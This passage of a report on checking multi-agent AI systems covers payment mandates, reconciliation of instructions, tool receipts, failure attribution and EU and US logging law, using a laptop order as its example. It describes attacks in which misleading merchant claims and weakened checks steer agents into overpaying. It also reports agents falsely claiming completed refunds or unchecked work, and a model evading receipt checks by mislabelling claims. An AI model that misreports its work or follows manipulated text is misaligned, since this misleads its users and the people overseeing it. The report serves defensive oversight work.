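The refusals reduced correct decisions by less than the last column suggests. The check refused 22 of Qwen3-8B's 48 harmless requests. Without the check, seven of those runs would have ended in an unsafe decision, 11 would have failed or ended in a refusal anyway, and only four would have ended correctly. The share of correct decisions fell by 8.3 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 2.8 points for gpt-oss-20b, and did not change for gemma-4-12b.

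The zeros are a best case because the researchers drew part of the check's word list from the same attacks they tested it on, and did not try an attacker who adapts to the check. The word list also fits their artificial requests much better than ordinary writing. The manager's message contains none of the words the check treats as signs of a requirement, so the version they tested would reject a correct list of her requirements and would not detect a missing one.

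### Signed purchases in AP2

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, similarly uses signed authorisations, called mandates, for purchases. A checkout mandate authorises the purchase of particular goods, and a payment mandate authorises the payment. Both contain a hash of the same checkout, so nobody can use the payment mandate for a different purchase without detection.

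If the manager is present, she approves the finished purchase. If she is away, she approves "open" mandates in advance, with constraints such as a maximum amount and a list of permitted suppliers. The agent later uses its own key to sign "closed" mandates for a specific purchase. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the supplier and the payment companies must then use ordinary code to check the purchase against the constraints.

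The specification describes this as checking that the purchase matches the user's intent, but the code can only compare the purchase with the constraints in the mandate. The specification's scope excludes how the agent works out what the user wants and how one shopping agent delegates to another, which are the steps where the manager's wording is most likely to change.

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that malicious text can't feasibly be kept from influencing an agent, and treats every agent as a potential attacker. AP2's constraints are meant to limit the damage when an agent chooses badly, but they can do that only if someone fills them in. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) found that AP2's sample agent for purchases with the user present left the constraints empty, and that the software treated an empty list as having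 no violations.

Constraints worked well against the problems they were written to prevent. In one set of tests by Louck and colleagues, a list of permitted payees blocked all 634 payments to the wrong recipient, and a price ceiling blocked all 534 inflated charges. The ceiling missed all 597 purchases with an unrequested extra item because the total had not changed. A separate check catches these by comparing the purchase with the products the merchant displayed.

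A misleading product description was harder to stop. A merchant's false claim about a cheaper product could persuade an agent to buy a more expensive one at its advertised price. This worked in 73.3% of tests on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the successor to the default model in AP2's samples, and in at least 23.3% of tests on each of 17 Google models. It worked in 41.1% of tests on GPT-5.5 but only 1.2% on Claude Opus 5, which often checked the claim with the merchant or suggested another product. The checks on the signed purchase rejected none of 68 successful attacks, because the products and prices in the record were genuine.

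### What a signature proves about the person

A signature shows only which key was used to sign, and in Chen and colleagues' design that key belongs to the orchestrator's program. A valid signature therefore shows where the list came from but doesn't show whether the manager has seen it, because she signs nothing.

AP2 provides stronger evidence because the user approves each mandate, or the open mandate behind it, on a screen that no language model controls. But the company that provides the agent may hold the signing key instead of the user, and the supplier then has to trust that company to sign only after the user has approved.

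Even a person's genuine approval may not match what they wanted. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 48 threats to AP2 and demonstrates the most serious. In one demonstration, a user asks for a camera at no more than $50 and plans to be away during the purchase. Misleading terms from the merchant and a weakened check inside the agent's software lead the agent to prepare a mandate with an $80 limit and no restriction on who receives the money. The approval screen describes a camera expected to cost $50 and presents the higher limit as room for checkout costs. The user approves, and the merchant later charges $80 for the same camera.

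Every signature in this case is valid, and the screen shows all the signed terms. The user agreed to the $80 ceiling, but only because of a misleading explanation. An auditor who saw only the mandate would conclude that the purchase was authorised. The original request for a $50 limit is the only evidence that something went wrong.

### Can user approval close the gap?

Approval before signing would let the manager catch a list that shows £950. Chen and colleagues recommend this approval step for actions that are hard to reverse, but they did not test it. Its value depends heavily on what the screen displays, as the camera purchase shows.

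Aviv and colleagues recommend that the screen show the exact maximum and state when there is no restriction on the payee. The program should reject a maximum above the user's stated limit, and sign only the exact text it displayed. For the laptops, the screen might include "Price: up to £900 each, including VAT" and "Supplier: any". The second line is useful because people can easily overlook a missing restriction. Showing the original message beside the list would also help the manager notice a missing requirement.

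A structured display makes some mistakes easier to find than others. *From Review to Reuse* (2026), a study of people checking an agent's finished work, reports that participants recalled more of the agent's main steps from a workflow diagram than from a chat. The diagram helped more clearly in two tasks where the mistake was visible in the workflow itself. In another task, the agent had assumed that a fictional place in a CV was in Europe, an error that doesn't change the sequence of steps. A manager checking a list of requirements might similarly spot a missing deadline but overlook a wrong assumption about VAT.

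Approving the list also doesn't settle choices the agent makes later. If the cheaper laptop seems unavailable, the agent might choose a more expensive one that still costs less than £900. Louck and colleagues propose asking the user before buying anything more expensive than the cheapest product that meets the request, unless the user has set a budget. This rule flagged all 68 of the manipulated purchases. It also interrupted all 16 harmless requests in which the more expensive product was the right choice and the user had set no budget, but none of the eight with a budget.

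A budget removes those interruptions but also gives the agent more freedom. With a £900 limit, the manager would get no warning about a misleading recommendation for an £890 laptop when a suitable one cost £700. The rule also can't help if the merchant promotes an inferior product at the lowest price.

Requiring approval more often would catch more of these choices but worsen approval fatigue. If they had to check every step, one participant in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) said, "I'd rather do it myself". Participants accepted fewer confirmations when the agent was accurate.

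Luitel suggests asking for approval again before especially serious actions, such as a bank transfer or the release of medical records. For the laptops, the final request should also show the manager any cheaper alternative.

### Where to check what a sub-agent can't

A sub-agent may receive a requirement word for word, with a valid signature, and still lack the information to follow it. Chen and colleagues built this problem into all their tasks. In one IT request, an outside vendor's network access had to be off if a security review was switched on. One sub-agent controlled the review setting and another controlled the access setting, so neither could tell from its own choice whether the combination was allowed.

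The same thing could happen if the manager approved buying 200 laptops and the orchestrator split the order between two sub-agents. Each could order 120 laptops without exceeding the limit of 200, but together they would buy 240. At £900 each, the extra 40 would cost £36,000.

A check of the combined decision would catch this, but too late if the sub-agents can place orders themselves. The company should therefore allow the sub-agents only to propose orders, and should release the order only after the combined decision passes the check.

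If the sub-agents have to act separately, they need a shared gateway that keeps a running total. It should reserve the first 120 laptops before approving that order, so that a second request for 120 fails even if it arrives at the same moment. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends checking authority at every tool call, but lists limits on the total across several actions among the main unsolved problems.

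Outside companies are less able to enforce a total. Each supplier sees only its own order. A payment company might see both orders, but AP2 allows, and does not require, payment companies to reject overlapping purchases under one mandate. Under the protocol, the agent is supposed to wait for a receipt rejecting the first purchase before signing a second, but this safeguard depends on the agent's own software working properly.

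Different requirements may therefore need to be checked in different places. A gateway can check each order against the £900 limit without seeing the others, but checking the total of 200 requires information about every order. Enforcing the ban on ordering requires a record of the manager's approval that the agents can't write.

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes a framework that specifies where each check belongs. Code tests strict limits before or during an action, reviews softer targets afterwards if necessary, and refers some decisions to a person. Sub-agents inherit the constraints of the agents above them. In a simulated purchasing task, the system broke no strict limits when the rules were exact, but violations rose as Besanson introduced errors into the rules and their enforcement. Besanson warns that if a rule misses a harmful action, the system is left "auditable against the wrong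 specification".

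## How can an instruction that was never carried out be found?

To find an instruction that was never carried out, someone has to start from the instruction and look for evidence that each requirement was met. Accountants call this kind of comparison reconciliation. A valid signature on the purchasing manager's requirements shows that nobody has altered them, and an intact log shows what the agents recorded, but neither shows that anyone cancelled the old laptop order. If no agent tried to cancel it, there may be no error or log entry to find.

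*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives an example from simulated customer service. An airline's agent told a customer that it had updated a reservation and refunded $686 to their card, but the database had no record of either. The conversation looked like a success, and the mismatch appeared only when a program compared the database with its expected state.

### Reconciling the laptop order

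The procedure has four steps:

1. Take the requirements from the manager's original message, because a handoff may already have lost one.
2. Give each requirement a deadline, and decide which record would show whether it was met.
3. Get that record from the system that the action should have changed, not from the agent.
4. Mark the requirement as met, broken, still open or unknown.

A requirement is "still open" when there is time left to meet it and the evidence doesn't yet settle whether it was met, so it may only need more time. It is "unknown" when the evidence is missing or fits either answer, and settling it takes better evidence.

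Suppose the sub-agent reports on Thursday that it has cancelled order 4471, but the request never reached the supplier. A program reconciles the three requirements at noon and 17:00 on Friday.

| Requirement | Deadline | Evidence | Friday 12:00 | Friday 17:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cancel order 4471 | Friday 17:00 | Supplier's record of the order | Order active, no request received: **still open** | Order still active: **broken** |
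| 2. Find a supplier for 200 laptops at £900 or less each | None given, so the program sets a review for Friday 17:00 | Written quotation | No quotation yet: **still open** | £740 each before VAT, £888 with it: **met** |
| 3. Place no order before the manager approves | Applies until she approves | Complete records of every way the agent could order | No new orders in the ordering system, email not searched: **unknown** | No change: **unknown** |

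The noon check is more useful for the cancellation than the one at 17:00, when the program can only record the failure. At noon, the agent's report and the supplier's record already disagree, and the manager still has five hours to telephone the supplier.

The result also depends on which record the program checks. If the company's own ordering system had logged "cancellation sent", a program that checked only that log would have marked the requirement as met. The supplier's record is better evidence because the supplier is the one who has to stop the delivery, but it can be out of date. If the supplier updates its records overnight, a cancelled order could look active for hours, so the program needs to allow for that delay before it reports a failure.

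The manager gave no deadline for finding a supplier, so without a review date that requirement could stay open indefinitely and never trigger an alert. The quotation meets her £900 limit whether or not she meant it to include VAT. If the quotation had been £890 with no mention of VAT, it would have been unclear whether the requirement was met.

### Why prohibitions are harder to check than duties

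A single confirmation from the supplier can show that the cancellation happened. One unapproved order is enough to show that the agent broke the ban on ordering, but showing that it obeyed the ban requires a complete log of every way it could have placed an order.

Showing that nobody carried out a duty is harder than showing that someone did. To show that nobody cancelled the old order, you need a record that would have included the cancellation. The supplier's order status makes this easier because "active" contradicts "cancelled", so nobody has to search for a missing request.

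Blocking one of the ways an agent could place orders can be simpler than logging it. If the agent never had access to the company's email, nobody needs to search the outgoing messages for orders. The records also have to cover the whole period from the manager's instruction to her approval, because a search at noon on Thursday would miss an order placed at 14:02 that day.

Logs that keep only part of the history can't meet this standard. In *Soei*, the study of one developer's work with coding agents, 19 of the 45 sessions lasted more than a day. A monitoring tool that reloaded at most 2 MiB of each session after a restart would have missed 48% of the recorded data, including any forbidden action in that part.

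### When an acknowledgement is overdue

A program that reconciles only at the deadline may find a missed instruction too late to fix it, so it should also watch for acknowledgements that don't arrive. *Soei* suggests that the program mark each requested change as "proposed", then update the mark to "acknowledged" if the change succeeds, "rejected" if it fails, or "timed out" if no result arrives within a set period or before the session ends. In this scheme, the program displays a change as made only after it is acknowledged.

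In the study, 40 of 3,548 requests to edit a file (1.1%) never succeeded. A log that recorded every request as a completed edit would have been wrong in those 40 cases.

Counting back from the deadline gives the alert times. Suppose the deadline for a cancellation is 17:00 on Friday. The supplier usually confirms within two hours, and the manager wants an hour to sort out any problem by telephone, so an agent has to send the request by 14:00. The program should raise an alert at 14:00 if no agent has reported starting, and another at 16:00 if the supplier hasn't confirmed.

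The timer has to run outside the agent, since an agent that has crashed can't report that it is late. Before alerting the manager, the program should check the supplier's record and resend the request with the same identifier. If only the reply was lost, this avoids a false alarm.

Resending an instruction doesn't help with every fault. *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduced five kinds of fault into a chain of arithmetic steps performed by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent recovered from a broken tool in all 30 runs by doing the calculation itself. It never recovered from corrupted context, conflicting results from other agents or a step taken too early, and retrying only repeated the error and delayed its discovery. The chain was artificial, but the same distinction would apply to the laptops. A retry may work if the ordering system was briefly down, but if the handoff gave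 the wrong order number, a retry would target the wrong order again.

### Matching an agent's claims to tool receipts

A program can check each claim in an agent's report, which can't by itself prove that the agent did the work. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a system that does these checks using signed records of tool calls. NabaOS relies on the runtime, the program that runs tools for the model.

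1. The model requests a tool call, and the runtime carries it out.
2. The runtime writes a receipt containing the tool's name, the time, hashes of the input and output, the number of results, and key facts from the output, such as the senders of emails.
3. It signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never receives, then gives the model the output and the receipt's number.
4. The model writes its answer and labels each claim with its type and the receipt that supports it.
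5. A checking program looks up the receipts and compares them with the claims.

The comparison depends on the type of claim. "Alice sent three emails" has to match a receipt with three results, and "there are no emails" has to match a receipt with no results. If the model infers that Alice is worried, the program can check that her emails exist, but it labels the worry as an inference. It flags claims without supporting evidence as ungrounded.

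Basu tested the system in four languages on 1,200 answers with planted errors (200 examples of each type) and 600 without.

| Planted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when there were results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact from a tool's output | 89.1% |
| A wrong number of results | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a fact | 82.3% |
| A source that the agent never opened | 78.4% |

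Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but these six rates average 87%. The system wrongly flagged 4% of the error-free answers and added about 12 milliseconds to each response. Asking the model the same question twice and flagging any differences caught only 45% of the errors, wrongly flagged 12% of the error-free answers and took several seconds. Real errors may be subtler than planted ones, so these rates may not hold in ordinary use.

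The system also depends partly on the model to label its claims. Models did this as requested in 85% to 92% of cases, and the program treated unlabelled answers as ungrounded. A model that labelled every inference as a tool result could evade part of the check, but a made-up tool call would still have no receipt.

A receipt shows that the runtime made a call and what the call returned. If the ordering system returns "cancelled" but its message never reaches the supplier, the receipt will be genuine and will match the agent's false claim that the order was cancelled. The claim might also pass a check against the receipt if the system returned "awaiting confirmation" and the runtime copied only the order number into the receipt.

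The published format has a smaller gap. Its signature covers the hash of the output but not the number of results or the key facts, although Basu writes that changing the number would invalidate the signature. Someone with access to the stored receipts could change those fields undetected unless the checking program recalculated them from the original output.

Receipts alone also can't reveal a requirement that the agent ignored and never mentioned, because there is no claim to compare with them. Reconciliation avoids this problem by starting from the manager's requirements. But receipts can help check whether the agent obeyed her ban on ordering. The runtime issues exactly one receipt for each tool call, so a complete set with none for the ordering tool shows that the agent didn't use that tool. It doesn't rule out an order by email or through a website. Basu tested receipts for detecting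 false claims, but not for this use.

### When the evidence is too old

A genuine record can also be out of date. If the supplier confirms the cancellation on Thursday and an agent accidentally reinstates the order on Friday morning, the laptops will arrive even though the confirmation is genuine.

For software work, *Soei* counts a task as verified only if a check ran after the last change and covered the files that changed. Any later edit returns the task to "claimed done". Yang and colleagues' example of a fix reported as "deployed and healthy" would not count as verified, because the health check applied to an older version.

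The developer's 45 sessions contained 2,336 exchanges, each running from one prompt to the next, and agents edited code in 893 of them. A set of rules classified 224 of these (25.1%) as ending without any check after the last edit. One of the researchers then inspected samples of 30. The rules were right about 25 of 30 exchanges they had labelled unverified and 29 of 30 they had labelled verified. The researchers used these results to correct the estimate:

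`(0.251 × 0.833) + (0.749 × 0.033) = 0.234`

The first term counts the exchanges correctly labelled unverified, and the second adds those wrongly labelled verified. The corrected estimate is that agents handed back 23.4% of code changes unverified, with a 95% confidence interval of 17.1% to 35.7%.

Agents did worse on their own to-do lists. They marked 322 items as completed after editing files, and in 186 cases (57.8%) they had run no check since the edit. Part of the difference may be that agents ticked off several items before running one check at the end.

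The unverified share depended heavily on what counted as a check. An early version of the rules missed informal checks, such as running the edited program or opening the page in a browser, and so put the share at 42.1%. Formal tests made up only 4.5% of the checks that agents ran.

"Unverified" code may still be correct, and the developer may have tested some of it by hand. More seriously, the prototype detects whether a check ran but not whether it passed. It therefore counts a failed test as verification, so the share of changes handed back without a successful check could be higher than the unverified share. The sessions also came from one person using one product, VS Code's Copilot agent.

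### Finding the step that failed

Once reconciliation shows that order 4471 is still active, someone has to find out why. The requirement may have disappeared in a handoff, or the sub-agent may have lacked access to the ordering system. Researchers call the search for the responsible step "failure attribution". Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, tested whether language models could identify that step from a log, and even capable models did poorly.

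Newer models do better but still often miss the failing step. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested two versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on the same benchmark. The models identified the failing step in 43% to 52% of logs averaging nine steps, and in 25% to 39% of logs averaging 29 steps. Judging by the scores, there were probably only 28 of these longer logs, so the gap between the best and worst model is about four logs. The models identified the responsible agent more often, in 57% to 82% of cases, which would at least help an investigator decide whose messages to read first.

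Zheng and colleagues also found that small open-weight models can contain more information about the failing step than they give in their answers. When asked, Qwen 7B named the right step in at most 14% of the short logs, while a simple classifier using the model's internal activations found it in 48%. The classifier had been trained on logs with known answers, so the result doesn't show that a better prompt could have produced the right answer from the model.

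*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models could find the first mistake in real failed runs of up to 200 steps, as marked by human annotators. The best model found it in 27% of software tasks and 32% of tasks done in a computer terminal. GPT-5.5 came within three steps of the mistake in 49% of the software tasks. Reading only the end of a log would rarely help, because 84% of the failed runs ended on a step that looked correct.

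Long logs are also hard to search because models tend to settle on the first plausible explanation. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 50 failed runs with a median log length of 286,000 tokens and asked models what kind of fault had caused each failure. They then prompted the models three more times to challenge their answer and look for evidence they had not yet read.

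This raised Claude Opus 4.8's F1 score, which reflects both missed faults and false alarms, from 0.471 to 0.608. Asking it to reconsider had almost no effect. For GPT-5.5, both kinds of prompt raised the score from 0.356 to 0.569. On the short Who&When logs, where there was little left to read, the extra searching lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy from 52% to 44%. An investigator should therefore ask for further searches only when much of the log remains unread.

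Rahman and colleagues tested older models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and newer ones may do better on the same runs. Some of the errors may also come from asking for a single decisive mistake, since they found none in about 43% of failed runs, where the failure built up gradually. *Who&When Pro* avoids disputes about the right answer by replaying a successful run up to a chosen point and then inserting a fault. Its 12,326 failed runs therefore have a known cause, but an inserted fault may not resemble one that arises naturally.

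For the laptop order, reconciliation shows the investigator that the cancellation failed. The investigator can then trace the failure through the messages and tool calls, as Srivastava and colleagues traced the missing field name. This is a much more specific task than asking a model what went wrong in a long log.

### Should code, a model or a person do the checking?

The table compares several automatic checks. The approximate figures follow from the published rates and the number of cases.

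| Check | What it looked for | Problems caught | Good cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code comparing claims with receipts (Basu) | Planted false claims | 87% to 91% | 4% |
| Keyword scan (Rahman and colleagues) | Unsafe actions | 23% | Not reported |
| Small text classifier (Advani) | False reports of success | 72% | About 5% |
| GPT-5.5 reading the log (Rahman and colleagues) | Failed software tasks | 82% | About 55% |
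| Claude Opus 4.6 reading the log (Rahman and colleagues) | Failed software tasks | 32% | About 17% |

These checks did different jobs, so they can't be ranked from the table, but it shows how much false alarm rates can vary. In the terminal tasks, GPT-5.5 caught 98% of the failures but also flagged about 80% of the successful runs. Its flags were right 79% of the time, compared with 75% for a program that flagged every run, since three quarters of the runs had failed.

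False alarms matter more when failures are rare. Suppose a company checks 1,000 requirements and 20 are broken. A checker with GPT-5.5's rates on software tasks would find about 16 of them and raise 539 false alarms. With the rates for receipts, it would find about 17 and raise 39 false alarms. A person could reasonably investigate the 56 alerts in the second case, but might soon start ignoring the 555 in the first.

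Models often judge an agent's success by appearances. In Advani's tests, five models tended to rate a task as successful when the agent ended with a confident message, even if the database showed that the task had failed. Giving them the full task specification barely helped. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that models accepted failed tasks because they overlooked limits such as a date or quantity, and rejected successful ones when the change wasn't visible on the screen.

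Advani recommends small classifiers for choosing which runs a person should review. When each method flagged 10% of runs, the classifier caught 72% of false successes and the best model caught 13%. The comparison is misleading because the published rates imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test cases but about 45% of the model's. By flagging only 10% of its runs, the model could have caught at most 22% of the false successes.

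The classifier still does better on a measure that doesn't depend on this mix. Given one false success and one real success, it ranked the false one as more suspicious about 83% of the time, compared with 64% for the best model. But it learned the wording of particular tasks, and its performance fell sharply when it moved between airline and retail conversations. The models were also older ones, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

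Both methods try to infer the outcome from the conversation, which is unnecessary if a program can query the affected system and check the order status or price directly. Code can also check some claims about how an agent worked, as Smyth and colleagues did when they used tool records to see which files an agent had opened. Code works poorly when the problem has no fixed form, as the keyword scan's results show.

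Models are better at investigating failures when they can gather evidence themselves. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, a model that could run code and tests investigated failed software tasks. Its agreement with human annotators reached 0.833, compared with 0.929 among the annotators themselves, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The benefit of running code varied between models, and weaker ones too often attributed failures to the task instead of the agent.

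People aren't a perfect standard either. Rahman and colleagues' annotators scored 0.77 on the same kind of scale for judging whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 for locating the first one. People also can't read hundreds of steps for every task an agent performs.

Code should check each requirement that has a clear record against that record, and a model should search the log when a requirement is broken. People should handle requirements whose status remains unknown and any costly decision that follows. In the laptop example, the program would find the active order at noon, a model could look for the point where the cancellation failed, and the manager could phone the supplier without waiting for the explanation.

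## What records do laws and standards require?

A company can check an outcome against the instruction behind it only if someone has kept the records. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, will require logs for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Some systems are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as ranking job applicants or identifying people at a distance by their faces. Others are products, or safety parts of products, covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices.

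An agent that buys office laptops would normally fall outside both annexes, so these rules would not require the purchasing manager's company to log anything. The rules would apply if the company used an agent to shortlist job applicants.

### Who has to log what in the EU

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must allow "the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. The logs have to cover events that are relevant to three purposes:

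- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially;
- monitoring by the provider once the system is on the market;
- monitoring by the deployer while the system is in use.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a copy of the article annotated with the Act's definitions, explains the two roles. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. The deployer is the person or organisation that uses it, unless the use is personal and non-professional.

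Article 12 specifies log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The article has no such list for hiring agents, so the provider has to work out which events are relevant.

Providers and deployers must both keep the logs under their control for as long as the system's purpose warrants, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, a law firm's copy of the rule, covers providers, and the European Commission's *Article 26* covers deployers. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires. Sharif recommends keeping logs for 12 months for high-risk systems, which is twice the Act's minimum.

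Keeping logs for six months could be too short for a hiring dispute. If an applicant complains in the seventh month, the employer might have already deleted the logs, although it would then have to defend six months as an appropriate period for a hiring system.

The phrase "under their control" matters more for agents than for ordinary software. If an employer uses a hiring agent through the provider's website, the provider may hold all the logs. If a third company runs one of the sub-agents, that sub-agent's logs may be outside the control of both the employer and the provider. The Act partly deals with this by requiring the provider to have a written agreement with the companies that supply its tools and components. The agreement must specify the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply, which could include a sub-agent's logs. Suppliers of free, open-source tools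 are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose AI model.

### When the EU duties start

None of these logging duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for the products in Annex I. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) took effect six days before the first deadline and postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The main reasons it gives are that technical standards, guidance and the national authorities that will enforce the rules were all late.

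A high-risk system put on the market before the relevant date is exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers every unit of the same type and model, so a company that first sold a hiring agent in November 2027 could still sell the same design in 2029 without meeting the logging rules. However, developers rarely leave agents unchanged for that long, and replacing the language model might count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

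For products, the Commission also has until August 2027 to specify where existing safety law gives equal or better protection. In those cases, it can limit several of the AI Act's duties, including those in Articles 12 and 19.

The amending law did not change the wording of the three logging articles, and it adds nothing to Article 12 about what an agent should log. It mentions "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the organisations that assess high-risk systems.

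### Does an "event" include the instruction?

Suppose a recruiter tells a hiring agent, "Shortlist ten applicants. Don't reject anyone because of a career break." The orchestrator passes only the first sentence to a sub-agent, which rejects five people who have had career breaks. A log of tool calls and scores would show the rejections, but not that the recruiter had prohibited them.

The Act doesn't define "events", so it is unclear whether the provider would have to log the recruiter's message. The best argument that it would is based on the purposes in Article 12. The lost prohibition created a risk of unfair rejections, and an investigator would need the original message to tell whether the recruiter, the orchestrator or the sub-agent caused that risk. The message also fits the Act's definition of input data, which covers data given to a system and used to produce its output.

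But Article 12 mentions input data only for remote biometric identification, and even there requires only the input that led to a match. If "events" already included every input, that requirement would add little. The argument isn't decisive, since the legislators may have wanted to guarantee a minimum for an especially sensitive use.

Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system on the basis of the "instructions for use", which means the provider's manual. An employer could follow the manual and still never compare the recruiter's message with what the sub-agent received.

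*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that the usual logs fall short of Article 12 when people and AI systems share high-risk work. These logs contain inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors. According to the paper, many serious failures come from confusion about roles, delegation and oversight, which such logs don't capture. It proposes recording, among other things, each transfer of authority, each point where a person was supposed to check the work, and who owned the final decision.

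No regulator or court has to follow this interpretation. Still, a provider that leaves the recruiter's instruction out of the log takes a legal risk, because it would struggle to show that the log can serve the three purposes. The case for logging every handoff word for word is weaker, since Article 12 requires only "a level of traceability" appropriate to the system's purpose. The Commission could settle both points in the guidelines it must issue on applying this part of the Act.

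### The AI AGENT Act in the United States

A bill in the US Senate covers ordinary consumer agents, which the EU's logging rules mostly leave out. Senator Mark Warner introduced the bill, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in the same day, and Warner cited the incident in support of the bill.

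The bill was pending in committee when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine analysed it in July. It will lapse if it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026), a discussion draft that Warner published in June, would let people appoint an AI agent to act for them on large online platforms, which would have to give the agent access. In return, the agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and the agent would owe its user certain duties. The draft defines a large platform as one with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. A major shopping site would qualify, but a laptop supplier's ordering system would almost certainly be too small.

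The draft requires an agent to keep real-time records of the actions it takes for the user and to provide them on request. It also bars the agent from acting in a way that is "inconsistent with the directions or reasonable expectations of the user". Neither a contract nor the user's consent can waive these duties.

The draft doesn't require the agent to record the user's directions. In Luitel's example of the user who asked an agent to find a shirt but not buy it, the agent's record would have to include the purchase but could omit the instruction. The purchase would break the duty to follow directions, but the user would need a copy of the original message to prove it. Users can also direct the agent to delete records, which could destroy evidence they need later. The draft sets no minimum period for keeping the rest.

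Vague instructions are another difficulty. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than expected. A complete record of the agent's actions would show the hotel and the price, but someone would still have to decide what the user could reasonably have expected.

### Consent before an agent passes on authority

The June draft also bars an agent from transferring the user's authority to "any other entity, agent, or artificial intelligence system operated by another entity" without the user's express, specific and revocable authorisation. Whoever receives the authority takes on the same duties as the original agent.

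It isn't clear whether this covers an orchestrator that delegates to sub-agents run by the same company. If "operated by another entity" applies to "agent" as well as to "artificial intelligence system", the company could pass work between its own agents without asking the user. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, a summary of the draft from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner, suggests a broader rule that an agent needs consent before it transfers any of its authority.

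Under the narrower reading, users wouldn't have to approve every sub-agent an orchestrator started, which could be dozens in one task. But handoffs inside a single company's system would get no special protection, and that is where requirements were lost or altered in most of the experiments described earlier. Consent wouldn't have prevented this anyway, because it covers a sub-agent's authority, not the wording of its handoff.

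Davis Wright Tremaine's account of the introduced bill includes the duties to follow the user's instructions and keep "auditable" real-time records. The account doesn't mention the limit on passing on authority, so that clause may have changed since June.

The FTC would enforce the law and, when setting a fine, count each affected user as a separate violation. The draft holds a provider responsible for its agents' breaches when they form "a pattern or practice". A provider that had taken reasonable measures to make its agents comply might therefore face no consequences for one missing record.

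### What NIST would have to do

The bill leaves the technical details to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards. Under the June draft, NIST would have 180 days to identify suitable open protocols for delegating tasks to agents, or write model standards if none exist. These would cover:

- credentials that limit an agent's authority and that the user can revoke;
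- checks of an agent's identity and registration;
- immediate communication of a revocation to the services concerned;
- auditable records of what agents do for users.

Davis Wright Tremaine expects that NIST might draw on work at the Internet Engineering Task Force. But the drafts there by Kuehlewind and Birkholz and by Sharif are unfinished, and 180 days would leave little time to agree on a record format.

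In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) quotes its argument that organisations must understand how identification, authentication and authorisation apply to agents to realise their benefits. The concept paper proposes a project and doesn't bind anyone.

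NIST also launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in 2026 and asked the public for information on agent security. In that request, NIST treated threats in multi-agent systems as a separate area of risk, and it plans to do the same in further reports.

Identity standards would help the purchasing manager find out which agent placed an order and whose permission it used, but not whether the agent had received her £900 limit. The standards on auditable records would have to cover instructions as well as actions to make that possible, and the June draft doesn't call for NIST to include instructions.

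### How the Singapore Consensus divides the work

The Singapore Consensus recommends much fuller records than either law requires, but it is voluntary. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries took part, including AI companies, government institutes and universities. One of the ten principles in its companion report on agents is auditability, meaning that authorised people can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during the work and afterwards.

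The table shows who has to do what under this principle, with the laptop order as an example.

| Who | Duty | In the laptop case |
|---|---|---|
| Agent developer | Build logs of inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, and a way for users to inspect what the agent did | The log contains the manager's message and the call that cancelled order 4471, and she can look up the cancellation |
| Deployer | Adapt the logging to its own use, protect the logs, make tampering detectable and set up alerts | Her company sends fingerprints of the log to an auditor and gets an alert if an agent places an order |
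| Whoever operates the orchestration layer | Keep the records consistent across agents and organisations | The orchestrator's record of message 17 matches the sub-agent's |

This division makes sense because a deployer can't log what the developer's program never captures, and a developer doesn't know which actions a particular company considers risky. It also makes someone responsible for the connections between agents, which neither the EU articles nor the US draft does explicitly.

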